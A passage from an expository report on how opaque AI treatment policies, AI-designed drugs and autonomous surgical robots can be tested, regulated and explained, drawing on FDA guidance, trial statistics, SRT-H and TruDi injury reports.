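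These cases show that doctors can be justified in using a treatment that nobody can explain. They don't justify using most of the treatment policies that AI has learned so far, because those policies have been tested only on old patient records, whereas metformin was tested in randomised trials.

### How a policy differs from a drug

Every metformin tablet contains the same molecule, so the results of a trial also apply to next year's tablets. An AI treatment policy gives different treatments to different patients, and a trial measures their average result. Suppose 20% of patients die under usual care, and a policy lowers this to 16% for nine patients in ten but raises it to 30% for the rest. Among 1,000 patients, 174 die instead of 200, so the trial is a success, even though there are ten extra deaths among the 100 patients whose risk rose.

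The average result of a drug trial can also hide groups of patients who were harmed. In a policy trial, investigators can look for such groups by comparing the two arms separately in, for example, patients with kidney disease, but they have to think of kidney disease first. With a drug, knowing which organ clears it from the body suggests which groups to check. The patients harmed by an opaque policy, however, may have nothing in common except an unusual combination of laboratory values.

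Some critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review think the comparison with drugs fails for another reason. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot explain how the drug works, but she knows her reasons for prescribing it and can decide against it if her patient is very unlike the people in the trials. With an opaque system, she doesn't know which of the patient's characteristics affected the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare her patient with the people in the system's training data. This works for characteristics such as age and ethnicity if the developer publishes them, but it doesn't help when the system relies on something nobody thought to describe, such as how often one hospital orders a particular blood test.

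The critics also doubt that results for an AI carry over from one hospital to the next as they usually do for a drug. They cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a Thai hospital, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen see this as a flaw in the algorithm and its data, which they say open development practices can reveal. They add that an explainable system can also be wrong. The Thai case seems to support them, since explaining each grading would not have helped the system grade poorly lit images. It also means that hospitals may need to test an AI locally, even when they would accept a drug based on trials elsewhere.

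A well-known failure with pneumonia is harder for the defenders to answer. Researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, and one model learned that asthma lowered the risk. This prediction was accurate because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Defenders rightly say that the mistake would have been to use an accurate prediction for a decision that nobody had tested. But the researchers found the problem by reading the rule in a simple model, while a trial would have found it only after patients had gone home and died.

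### What a known mechanism adds to a trial

Knowing how a drug works helps doctors with patients and drug combinations that its trials did not include. Researchers understand how acetaminophen damages the liver much better than how it relieves pain. The liver turns part of each dose into a toxic by-product and neutralises it with glutathione. In an overdose, the glutathione runs out and liver cells die. Doctors can therefore predict that malnourished patients, who have less glutathione, are at greater risk. They can also see why acetylcysteine, which helps the liver make more glutathione, works as an antidote. Doctors would not have learned either from trials of ordinary doses for headaches.

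More trials cannot easily replace this knowledge. A thousand common drugs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million combinations of three, and almost none of these will ever have its own trial. But a pharmacologist who knows which enzyme breaks down a drug can predict trouble with any other drug that blocks that enzyme.

Knowing how a treatment works also helps doctors identify people who should not have it. The body converts codeine into morphine, and some people inherit an enzyme variant that does this so fast that an ordinary dose can stop their breathing. A trial could easily miss this kind of harm. If a treatment harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

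A known mechanism can also make a positive result more believable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, has traditionally looked for two successful trials. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. In June 2026 the FDA proposed accepting a single main trial with confirmatory evidence in more cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). That evidence can include information about the drug's mechanism.

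How much a single trial proves depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a trial passes 80% of those and 2.5% of the others. About 80 drugs that work and 22 that don't will pass, so about 78% of the drugs that pass work. If only 10 of the 1,000 work, as could easily happen when a computer has searched through every possibility, about 8 drugs that work and 25 that don't will pass, so about three-quarters of the drugs that pass don't work.

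A well-supported mechanism makes a positive trial result more likely to be real, but so would a good track record. If 30% of an AI's earlier proposals had turned out to work, about 93% of the treatments it proposed that succeeded in a single trial would really work, whether or not anyone could explain them. A track record can therefore do much of what a mechanism does to make a benefit credible, but it is a poor substitute when a doctor wants to know what will happen if her patient also takes an antifungal drug.

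### Old drugs for new diseases

A new use for an old drug is probably the least risky discovery an AI can make. TxGNN, a neural network that a Harvard team published in 2024, learned from a graph that links diseases, genes, proteins and drugs. It ranks nearly 8,000 drugs as possible treatments for about 17,000 diseases, many of which have no approved drug. Joseph Coates's drug combination came from a system with the same purpose.

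Doctors already know the usual doses of these drugs, their interactions and many of their rare harms. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, is now a treatment for multiple myeloma. Doctors can use it because they know that pregnant women must not take it. But the old safety record may not cover a higher dose, a longer course, sicker patients or a new combination.

The old record also can't show that the drug works against the new disease. TxGNN chooses from about 136 million pairs of drug and disease, so if it wrongly favoured only 1 in 10,000 of them, there would still be 13,600 false leads. Researchers need randomised trials to tell these from the real ones. But US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions without such a trial, and companies have little reason to pay for trials of cheap generic drugs. Doctors can therefore act on AI proposals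 one patient at a time. Remissions like Coates's become news, while nobody counts the patients who didn't improve. A registry of everyone treated on such a system's advice would record these failures, though it would not replace a trial.

### A molecule designed with AI

A new molecule has no safety record, so it has to go through the whole sequence of trials. The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) explains that one of the company's AI systems searched published research, biological networks and molecular data from scarred tissue for a protein to target, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK highly. A second system generated and refined molecules to block it.

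The company tested the drug in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. It randomly assigned them to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Patients on the highest single daily dose, 60 mg, gained an average of 98.4 mL in forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL.

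The phase 2a trial of INS018_055 gives encouraging but weak evidence of benefit. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)* lists safety and tolerability as the primary objective. Each group had about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could change the averages considerably. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all groups. But a harm that occurred in none of the roughly 53 patients who took the drug could still affect up to about 5% of patients.

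In July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the start of a phase 3 trial that will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The company skipped phase 2b, when developers usually test doses in more patients, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, spoke at the launch about outperforming the standard of care (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). But a comparison with placebo won't show directly whether rentosertib is better than the existing drugs.

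London's argument works well here. Perhaps nobody can trace why the software ranked TNIK so highly, but every patient in the trial gets the same molecule, and the trial tests it as well as it would if a chemist had thought of it. Researchers also know rentosertib's target and several of the signalling pathways that the target affects, so the drug itself is not unexplained. Some of these pathways also help healthy tissue to renew itself, which suggests where to look for side effects.

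### A treatment for one patient

Some treatments cannot be tested in a randomised trial because only one patient will ever receive them. In 2025, for example, doctors treated a baby known as KJ, who had a severe metabolic disease called CPS1 deficiency, with a gene-editing drug they had built to correct his own mutation.

The FDA set out how it might judge such cases in a February 2026 draft, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. A developer has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that the therapy acts on it or on something closely connected to it. The developer also needs good data on what happens to untreated patients, and confirmation that the therapy reached its target. Patients must also improve clinically, or on a biomarker known to predict clinical benefit. Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene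 editing therapies* notes that FDA leaders had used KJ's treatment as a model. The course of his disease without treatment was well known, and the drug had edited 42% of liver cells in mice.

Mondaq's *FDA Proposes New Evidence Playbook For Individualized Therapies* (2026) explains that the legal standard for approval stays the same. The proposal changes the evidence that can meet it. If all children with a certain mutation deteriorate, and one child improves after doctors correct the mutation, luck is an unlikely explanation. The mechanism and the history of untreated patients then partly replace a control group. This requires a good history, and RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program* reports that NORD, a US organisation for people with rare diseases, is sceptical that the FDA will accept such histories in practice.

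Strong evidence for how a treatment works can even help extend approval to versions that no patient in the trial received. The FDA said in its press release that such evidence could justify adding versions of a gene-editing drug for mutations that the original trial did not include. A second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), was released in October, with comments due by 27 November, and describes how one application could cover a family of such drugs. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* (2026) quotes analysts who expect later versions to rely mainly on laboratory evidence. The FDA's February and October drafts are both non-binding, and the February one was still marked as a draft in June. If follow-up shows that an approved treatment is less safe or effective than it seemed, the FDA may withdraw it.

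Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support the idea for extremely rare diseases, but they warn about its scope in a comment in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The draft limits the framework to cases where a randomised trial is infeasible, but FDA leaders have publicly suggested that it could extend to common diseases. Their worry seems justified, because a trial is usually possible for a common disease, and beta-carotene had a plausible mechanism too.

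A gene-editing drug could meet these criteria even if an AI designed it by a process that no one can follow, because a laboratory can check which part of the genome the drug changes. But an unexplained combination of cancer drugs for one patient has no trial and no established mechanism, so the framework does not cover it. For a stable, long-term condition, the patient can sometimes switch between the AI's choice and the usual treatment in random order, ideally without knowing which is which. This works for pain or blood pressure, where effects appear and fade quickly, but it was not an option for Coates.

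### How to test the policy itself

No trial can test every treatment that an AI might choose for an individual, but researchers can test the system that makes the choices. They usually begin in shadow mode, in which the AI recommends treatments but doctors don't act on them. Researchers can then find crashes, missing data and absurd doses without risk to patients, but they can't find out whether the AI's treatment would have helped. They also can't test a whole course of treatment. If the AI would have given less fluid at noon than the doctor did, the patient's condition at four o'clock still reflects the doctor's dose. The AI's next recommendation is therefore for a condition that the patient might never have reached under its care.

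Investigators have to randomise patients to AI-directed or usual care to measure the AI's effect on them. They should compare deaths, complications and other outcomes that matter to patients. Judging the AI by how often it agrees with doctors would mean counting every better treatment it discovered as an error. If doctors can override the AI during the trial, the result may not hold once a hospital lets it direct treatment without them.

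A trial that randomly assigns patients to the AI's or the doctor's choice of treatment can need a very large number of patients, because the two choices will often be the same. If they match 80% of the time, an improvement of 5 percentage points in the remaining cases shrinks to 1 point overall. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the trial would have to randomise about 25 times as many as one limited to disagreements. Investigators can instead have the doctor and the AI each commit to a choice and randomise only when they differ. They would have to screen five patients to find one disagreement, but would still need only a fifth as many people in total. However, doctors will refuse to randomise patients when the AI's choice looks dangerous to them, so the trial will leave out the choices that seem riskiest, where its evidence would be most valuable.

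Doctors may also learn from the AI and change how they treat the comparison group. Investigators can avoid this by randomising whole hospitals, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, 3,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,000 independently randomised ones.

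Even a good trial can miss harms that are rare, appear late or affect only unusual patients. If an AI gives a dangerous combination of treatments to 1 patient in 2,000, a trial in which it treats 1,000 patients has a 39% chance of including any such patient, and even then one extra death would hardly stand out.

A trial also needs rules for stopping. Suppose investigators expect 5% of patients to die and agree to pause if 3 of the first 20 do. If the AI is harmless, they still have about an 8% chance of pausing. If it has tripled the death rate to 15%, they have a 40% chance of continuing. Checking more often helps them catch harm sooner but causes more false alarms. Testing five times at the 5% level as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, so investigators set stricter thresholds for interim checks. These rules will not detect a harm that takes years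 to appear.

An update creates a different treatment policy. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) describes the FDA's rules for software makers that want to include planned changes in their original application. Before releasing a new version, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examine each one where the recommended treatment differs. Comparing only average scores can miss worse results in one group of patients when another group's results improve. Stored cases cannot show what happens to patients who receive the new treatments, so a large change needs another trial.

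After an AI is released, hospitals have to keep following outcomes. This can reveal rare and late harms and show that the AI is performing worse as patients or other treatments change. But if every patient gets the AI's treatment, there is no one to compare them with, and a slow rise in deaths could have many causes. A hospital could keep a small random share of patients on usual care for comparison, at least while it is unclear which treatment is better.

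The FDA is considering a similar mix of tests for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a discussion paper from August describes an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test a system's knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm its performance under realistic clinical conditions. The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for repeated testing and sample reviews afterwards. That could bring useful systems to patients sooner, but some harms would then be discovered in ordinary patients instead of trial volunteers, who know they are taking part in an experiment.

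### When AI supplies the evidence

Companies also use AI to produce some of the evidence in drug applications, so regulators have to judge a treatment partly on the output of a model that may be opaque. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on this, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review Regulatory Update* summarises its seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it and assesses the risk if the model is wrong. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

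This is close to London's view. The draft treats opacity as a problem, alongside biased data and declining performance, but a company deals with it mainly through testing that gets stricter as the risk rises. The framework covers models whose output supports a claim about safety, effectiveness or quality, so it would apply to the software that first picked out TNIK only if Insilico offered the software's ranking as evidence that rentosertib works.

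The government's guidance database still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among FDA leaders had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) still described the American and European rules as evolving. The FDA has moved further on laboratory evidence. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes a September rule that explicitly counts computer modelling among the nonclinical studies a company can submit. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

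A more ambitious plan would use simulation in the clinical trial itself. On 30 September 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research for the US government, launched a programme called SURPASS. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) lists the programme's aims, which include statistical methods that stay valid however often researchers look at the data, "digital twins" (models that predict how a patient would fare), and a reduced need for large control groups. The programme is at an early stage, and teams had until 30 November to submit summaries of their proposals.

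Simulating a control group is easier than simulating a new treatment, since records of usual care are plentiful. The safest way to use a digital twin is to keep randomising patients and use the twin's predictions to adjust for some of the chance variation between them. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real outcomes, the trial needs 25% fewer patients, for example 450 instead of 600. Errors in the predictions make the trial less efficient but don't favour either arm.

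Replacing control patients with digital twins reduces the number of patients needed further, but also increases the risk of a false result. Suppose 20% of patients would die under usual care, the twins predict 22%, and the new drug does nothing. If the twins replace the whole control group, the drug will appear to save 2 patients in every 100, and enrolling more patients will only make this false result look more certain. Keeping some real controls allows researchers to check the twins' predictions, but the check is weak if there are few controls. With 100 real controls, the margin of error on a death rate of 20% is about 8 percentage points, so the check can expose a badly wrong model but not an error of 2 points.

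## What changes when the AI performs the surgery?

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon makes all the decisions. The surgeon moves a pair of handles at a console, and the robot's instruments copy the movements inside the patient. Surgeons used the best-known system of this kind, the da Vinci, for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a paper on teaching a robot to remove an appendix.

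A few surgical robots do more than copy the surgeon's movements. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched FDA databases in December 2023 and sorted the 49 surgical robots they found by level of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | FDA-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
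| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes new systems steadily coming to market, so the totals are probably higher now.

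The three Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The bone-milling robot, TSolution One, designs a plan around the patient's anatomy and, once the surgeon approves it, cuts the bone while the surgeon watches. None of this requires an opaque model. Lee and colleagues found that most autonomy in surgical robots so far comes from conventional control loops, in which a machine measures what it is doing and corrects itself. Makers had told the FDA about machine learning in only two of the 49 robots, and those two used it for jobs such as moving the camera and taking measurements.

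Experts disagree about the levels. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, because in all three the machine itself acts on the tissue after the surgeon sets the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0 (no autonomy). *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a more useful approach from an international technical report, which divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. TSolution One uses a form of prior review, in which the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the cutting.

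Reviewing the plan beforehand works well for these operations because the target holds still. Bone keeps its shape while the robot cuts it, and in laser eye surgery the surgeon first fixes the eye in place. But a gallbladder stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and it may bleed. A plan made before surgery can become wrong after the first cut, so the surgeon or the machine has to keep making decisions during the operation.

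### A robot that learned from recorded operations

A team led from Johns Hopkins University built a robot system that makes such decisions itself. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes with clips, and then cuts, the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the artery that supplies the gallbladder.

SRT-H consists of two models. The higher one plans in words. It produces an instruction for the current task, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that indicates whether the robot needs correcting, according to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025). The lower model receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction otherwise, and turns it into movements of the instruments. A surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

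The instructions make SRT-H easier to follow than a single network that goes straight from images to movement. They also differ from a post hoc explanation, because the lower model acts on them. A surgeon who reads the instruction to move the left gripper knows what prompted the movement, but she can't see why the higher model gave that instruction or why the lower one moved the gripper along a particular path.

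Both models learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs, about 20 hours in total. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot by hand while a computer recorded the camera images and the position of every instrument. They divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on each tube and cuts the tube, returning to a starting position after every clip and cut.

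The assistants also recorded recoveries, in which they deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to get it back and finish the task. Recovery matters because the risk of failure grows over a long procedure. If a robot succeeds at each task 95% of the time and can't recover from failures, it will complete all 17 tasks in about 42% of operations. If it can repair nine out of ten failures, this rises to about 92%.

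Kim and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed the clipping and cutting on all eight without human intervention. The project page shows some of the errors the robot corrected on its own. In one case, the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once, and the higher model redirected it to one. In others, the clip applier overshot its target or the gripper failed to grab the gallbladder. The robot also performed well when the team added red dye to look like blood.

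Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed in one operation out of five would still have about a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The training conditions were also much easier than an operation on a patient. Before the recordings began, people had dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. This step is difficult and dangerous in a real operation, because a surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct can cut the wrong one. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct, so the recordings leave out the cases in which the tubes are hardest to tell apart. A third robotic arm held the tissue in position, the camera stayed still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. A dead pig's gallbladder also doesn't bleed or move with breathing.

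Cutting had the fewest real examples of any action. To use each organ many times, the assistants placed clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They cut each tube only in its last demonstration. With two tubes in each of 34 organs, the 18,000 demonstrations included at most 68 real cuts. Where the scissors had stopped early, the team calculated how they would have closed and added that movement to the data.

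### Operations on living animals

Robots had operated on live pigs before SRT-H. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an earlier Johns Hopkins system, stitches together two ends of intestine. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that an early version did this in a live pig through a large incision and with considerable human guidance. In 2022 an updated version did so through small incisions in four live pigs. It followed a fixed plan and still needed specially marked tissue and a highly controlled environment.

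STAR was more like the bone-milling robots, since surgeons could inspect its plan beforehand. SRT-H can adapt to differences between organs, but nobody can read its decisions in advance. Its ability to adapt to a living body is also unproven.

The rabbit experiment in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* comes closer to combining the two. The team collected training data without a robot by recording surgeons' movements with devices mounted on hand-held instruments. Their robot learned from 849 demonstrations in living animals and completed an appendix removal in three of four live rabbits. With so few animals, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

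The team calls this shared autonomy, because a surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation came next. A separate model was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. The team reports that earlier training on tissue outside the body did not change any of the robot's decisions in the living animals. Perhaps the robot had already learned from the live demonstrations everything it could have learned from dead tissue. Either way, the finding is a reason not to assume that SRT-H's results would carry over to a living patient.

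*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports that there have been no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. The review is mainly about chest surgery, and trials may have started since. Its statement must also exclude programmed machines such as eye lasers, which routinely treat patients. But it fits the other evidence, in which the most advanced tests of robots with learned policies have involved a few animals.

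### Taking over in the middle of an operation

A doctor who discovers a bad prescription the next morning can often phone the patient before much harm is done. If a pump gives too much insulin, the wearer can eat some sugar. Surgeons can repair some wrong cuts, but they can't undo them. Watching a recording after the operation may help later patients, but it can't prevent harm to the patient who has already had the surgery.

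The surgeon therefore has to catch the error as it happens. Suppose an instrument moves at 10 mm per second, and the surgeon takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, decide to intervene and press a pedal. The instrument travels 15 mm in that time, and the artery beside it may be only a few millimetres wide. A 0.2-second delay in the connection between the pedal and the robot would add another 2 mm.

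A slower robot gives the surgeon more time. To travel less than 2 mm during the same 1.5-second response, the instrument would have to move at about 1.3 mm per second. A movement of 100 mm would then take 75 seconds instead of 10. This might be acceptable for the last few millimetres before a cut, but moving that slowly throughout would make the operation very long, and time under anaesthetic has risks.

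After stopping the robot, the surgeon also has to take over the operation. She may find one instrument pulling on the gallbladder and another holding a half-closed clip, without knowing what the robot was about to do. She has to work out which tubes it has already clipped and whether letting go would tear something. If she had been operating by hand, she would already know all this.

Better robots could make it harder for surgeons to take over. If a surgeon supervises 200 operations a year and has to take over in 5% of them, she operates only ten times a year, each time in a situation that the robot couldn't handle. A surgeon who trained before such robots existed can draw on years of practice, but her successor may never have had that practice.

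### Limits that don't depend on understanding

Engineers can prevent some injuries without knowing why a robot chose a movement. One method is to mark a forbidden zone, such as the area around a major artery. The robot uses its joint angles to calculate where each instrument is, and its controller rejects any command that would move an instrument into the zone. The controller can also limit speed, or stop the robot if an instrument presses too hard. Engineers can test these limits separately from the learned policy, and the limits still apply if an update changes that policy completely.

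However, a forbidden zone works only if the artery is where the map shows it. If the zone extends 3 mm beyond the artery and the tissue shifts by 5 mm, an instrument can reach the artery without entering the zone. Software could follow the artery on camera and move the zone with it, but if a neural network does the tracking, the safeguard also depends on an opaque model.

Force limits can stop a gripper from tearing tissue. They protect much less against mistakes with scissors, because cutting the wrong tube may take no more force than cutting the right one. Limits on movement also don't help a robot detect bleeding outside the camera's view. A robot that stops whenever it reaches a limit can cause harm, for example if it stops while closing a bleeding vessel, so a hard stop is safe only if someone is ready to continue the operation.

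A pause for approval can catch the errors that these limits miss. In SRT-H's sequence, the robot could stop before each of the six clips and two cuts, which would add 80 seconds at ten seconds per check. Before a cut, the surgeon would check that the scissors were around the right tube and that there were clips on both sides. She could judge this from the picture without knowing the robot's reasons. This seems the best safeguard for actions that can't be undone, if people have exposed the anatomy well enough to recognise it. Still, a surgeon who has approved hundreds of correct cuts may stop looking carefully, which is automation bias again. The instrument could also slip after she approves the cut.

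Existing Level 2 and Level 3 robots depend on the surgeon's approval, but Lee and colleagues doubt that such approval will be enough for robots with more autonomy. In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft on what makers of surgical robots should submit. Its subjects include delay, instrument motion and position control, according to Kelly. The agency also scheduled a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities for 2 and 3 December.

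### New movements and new operations

A robot might perform a familiar step with a movement that surgeons don't use, such as passing a needle through tissue at an odd angle. It might also perform an operation that no surgeon has performed, by removing or joining different parts of the body. The two carry different risks, and there is much more evidence for new movements than for new operations.

Systems that learn by imitation mostly reproduce what people showed them. SRT-H can react to a missed grasp, and the exact path of its instruments may be new each time, but people defined all 17 tasks and their order. SRT-H cannot find out whether a patient would do better keeping the gallbladder. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, describes imitation learning as brittle in unfamiliar states. If the robot does something strange, it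 is therefore more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a better technique.

Reinforcement learning leaves more room for new movements, since a robot in a simulator can try millions of them and keep those that earn the most reward. A reward for neat, quick stitches might lead to a technique that no surgeon has taught. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* reports that policies trained in simulators have already carried out small assisting tasks in living bodies. A surgeon can often check the result of an unfamiliar movement, for example by looking for gaps between the stitches. Hidden damage is more worrying. If simulated tissue is tougher than real tissue, the robot may learn to pull too hard, and the damage may appear only days later.

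Discovering a new operation would require a different kind of simulator. A simulator used to find a better operation for bowel cancer would have to predict leaks, infections and whether the cancer came back years later, as well as how tissue stretches in a gripper. Learning from hospital records would have the same problem as the sepsis policies, because the records contain only operations that surgeons have already performed. None of these systems has produced a new kind of surgery. TSolution One creates a new plan for each patient, but always for the same familiar operation.

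If an AI did propose a new operation, surgeons might not need a robot to test it. They could perform it themselves and compare it with the usual operation in a randomised trial, just as doctors can test giving vasopressin earlier without using the algorithm that suggested it. If the operation relied on a new movement that only the robot can make, investigators would have to test the robot and its policy together.

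### Injuries linked to AI navigation

AI can also contribute to an injury even when the surgeon makes every movement. Navigation systems show surgeons where their instruments are in relation to the patient's anatomy, and some now use AI to build that picture. In July 2026, the FDA authorised one such system, TESSA, for joint surgery. Its AI turns scans into a 3D model of the patient's anatomy and overlays the model on the live video (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*).

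The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly TruDi's first three years. In 2021, Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to the system. Since then, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull.

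Two patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both sued in Texas. One, Erin Ralph, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Reuters could not see those records or verify the allegations. The same surgeon operated on both women, so we can't use their cases to distinguish a fault in the device from a problem with how he used it.

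Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Johnson & Johnson, which owned Acclarent when it added the AI, referred questions to Integra.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it about nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Hospitals may also report more problems once they have heard of others. But they may fail to report many injuries, so the true number of injuries could be higher. The FDA's reports can be incomplete and are not designed to establish causes.

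It is also unclear whether the alleged errors came from the part of TruDi that uses AI. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the doctor chooses. Tracking the instruments is a separate task that a navigation system has to do with or without AI. A tracking error could therefore explain a wrong position on the screen. But a model that mislabelled the anatomy could mislead the surgeon in much the same way, because the screen would show the instrument in the right place but label the anatomy around it incorrectly.

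The same difficulty affects reports about other devices. RBC's *Reuters описал опасности ИИ, помогающего хирургам при операциях*, a Russian summary of the investigation, cites at least 1,400 FDA reports about problems with AI devices from 2021 to October 2025. Only 115, about 8%, mentioned software or algorithms. Some of the others may have had nothing to do with AI, but a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen often can't tell whether software caused the error.

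ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI-related errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports may reveal patterns that a single hospital would miss. To calculate an injury rate, investigators would also need to know how many operations used each device. To find the cause of a particular injury, they would need a recording of what the screen showed at the time and a scan showing where the instrument had really been.

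## Do the reasons an AI gives make its decisions checkable?

Doctors are more likely to ask for reasons when an AI chooses a drug than when a surgical robot makes a cut, because a supervising surgeon can often judge a cut by looking at it, and a drug can't be judged that way before the patient takes it. Developers can attach some kind of explanation to almost any model, but an explanation only helps a doctor check a decision if the explanation would look different when the decision is wrong.

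### Four explanations for one patient

In an invented example, a 72-year-old woman is in hospital with severe pneumonia, and an AI recommends adding a steroid to her antibiotics. It estimates that the steroid would lower her risk of death by 8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the average pneumonia patient.

A *feature attribution* divides that difference among the model's inputs. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used method, does this with a formula from game theory for sharing winnings among players. Suppose only two inputs matter, her platelet count and her C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, and both are high. The model's estimate is 1 point with average values for both, 3 with her CRP and an average platelet count, 2 with her platelet count and an average CRP, and 8 with both of her values. If SHAP replaces the average CRP with hers first, CRP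 adds 2 points and platelets then add 5. If it replaces the platelet count first, platelets add 1 and CRP then adds 6. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 4 points to CRP and 3 to platelets, which add up to the difference of 7.

These averages don't show that most of the effect comes from the combination. Alone, the two inputs add 2 points and 1 point, and the other 4 appear only when both are high. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a method related to SHAP that reports such combinations separately. Every extra input doubles the number of combinations. With 20 inputs there are more than a million, so the software has to estimate the result from a sample.

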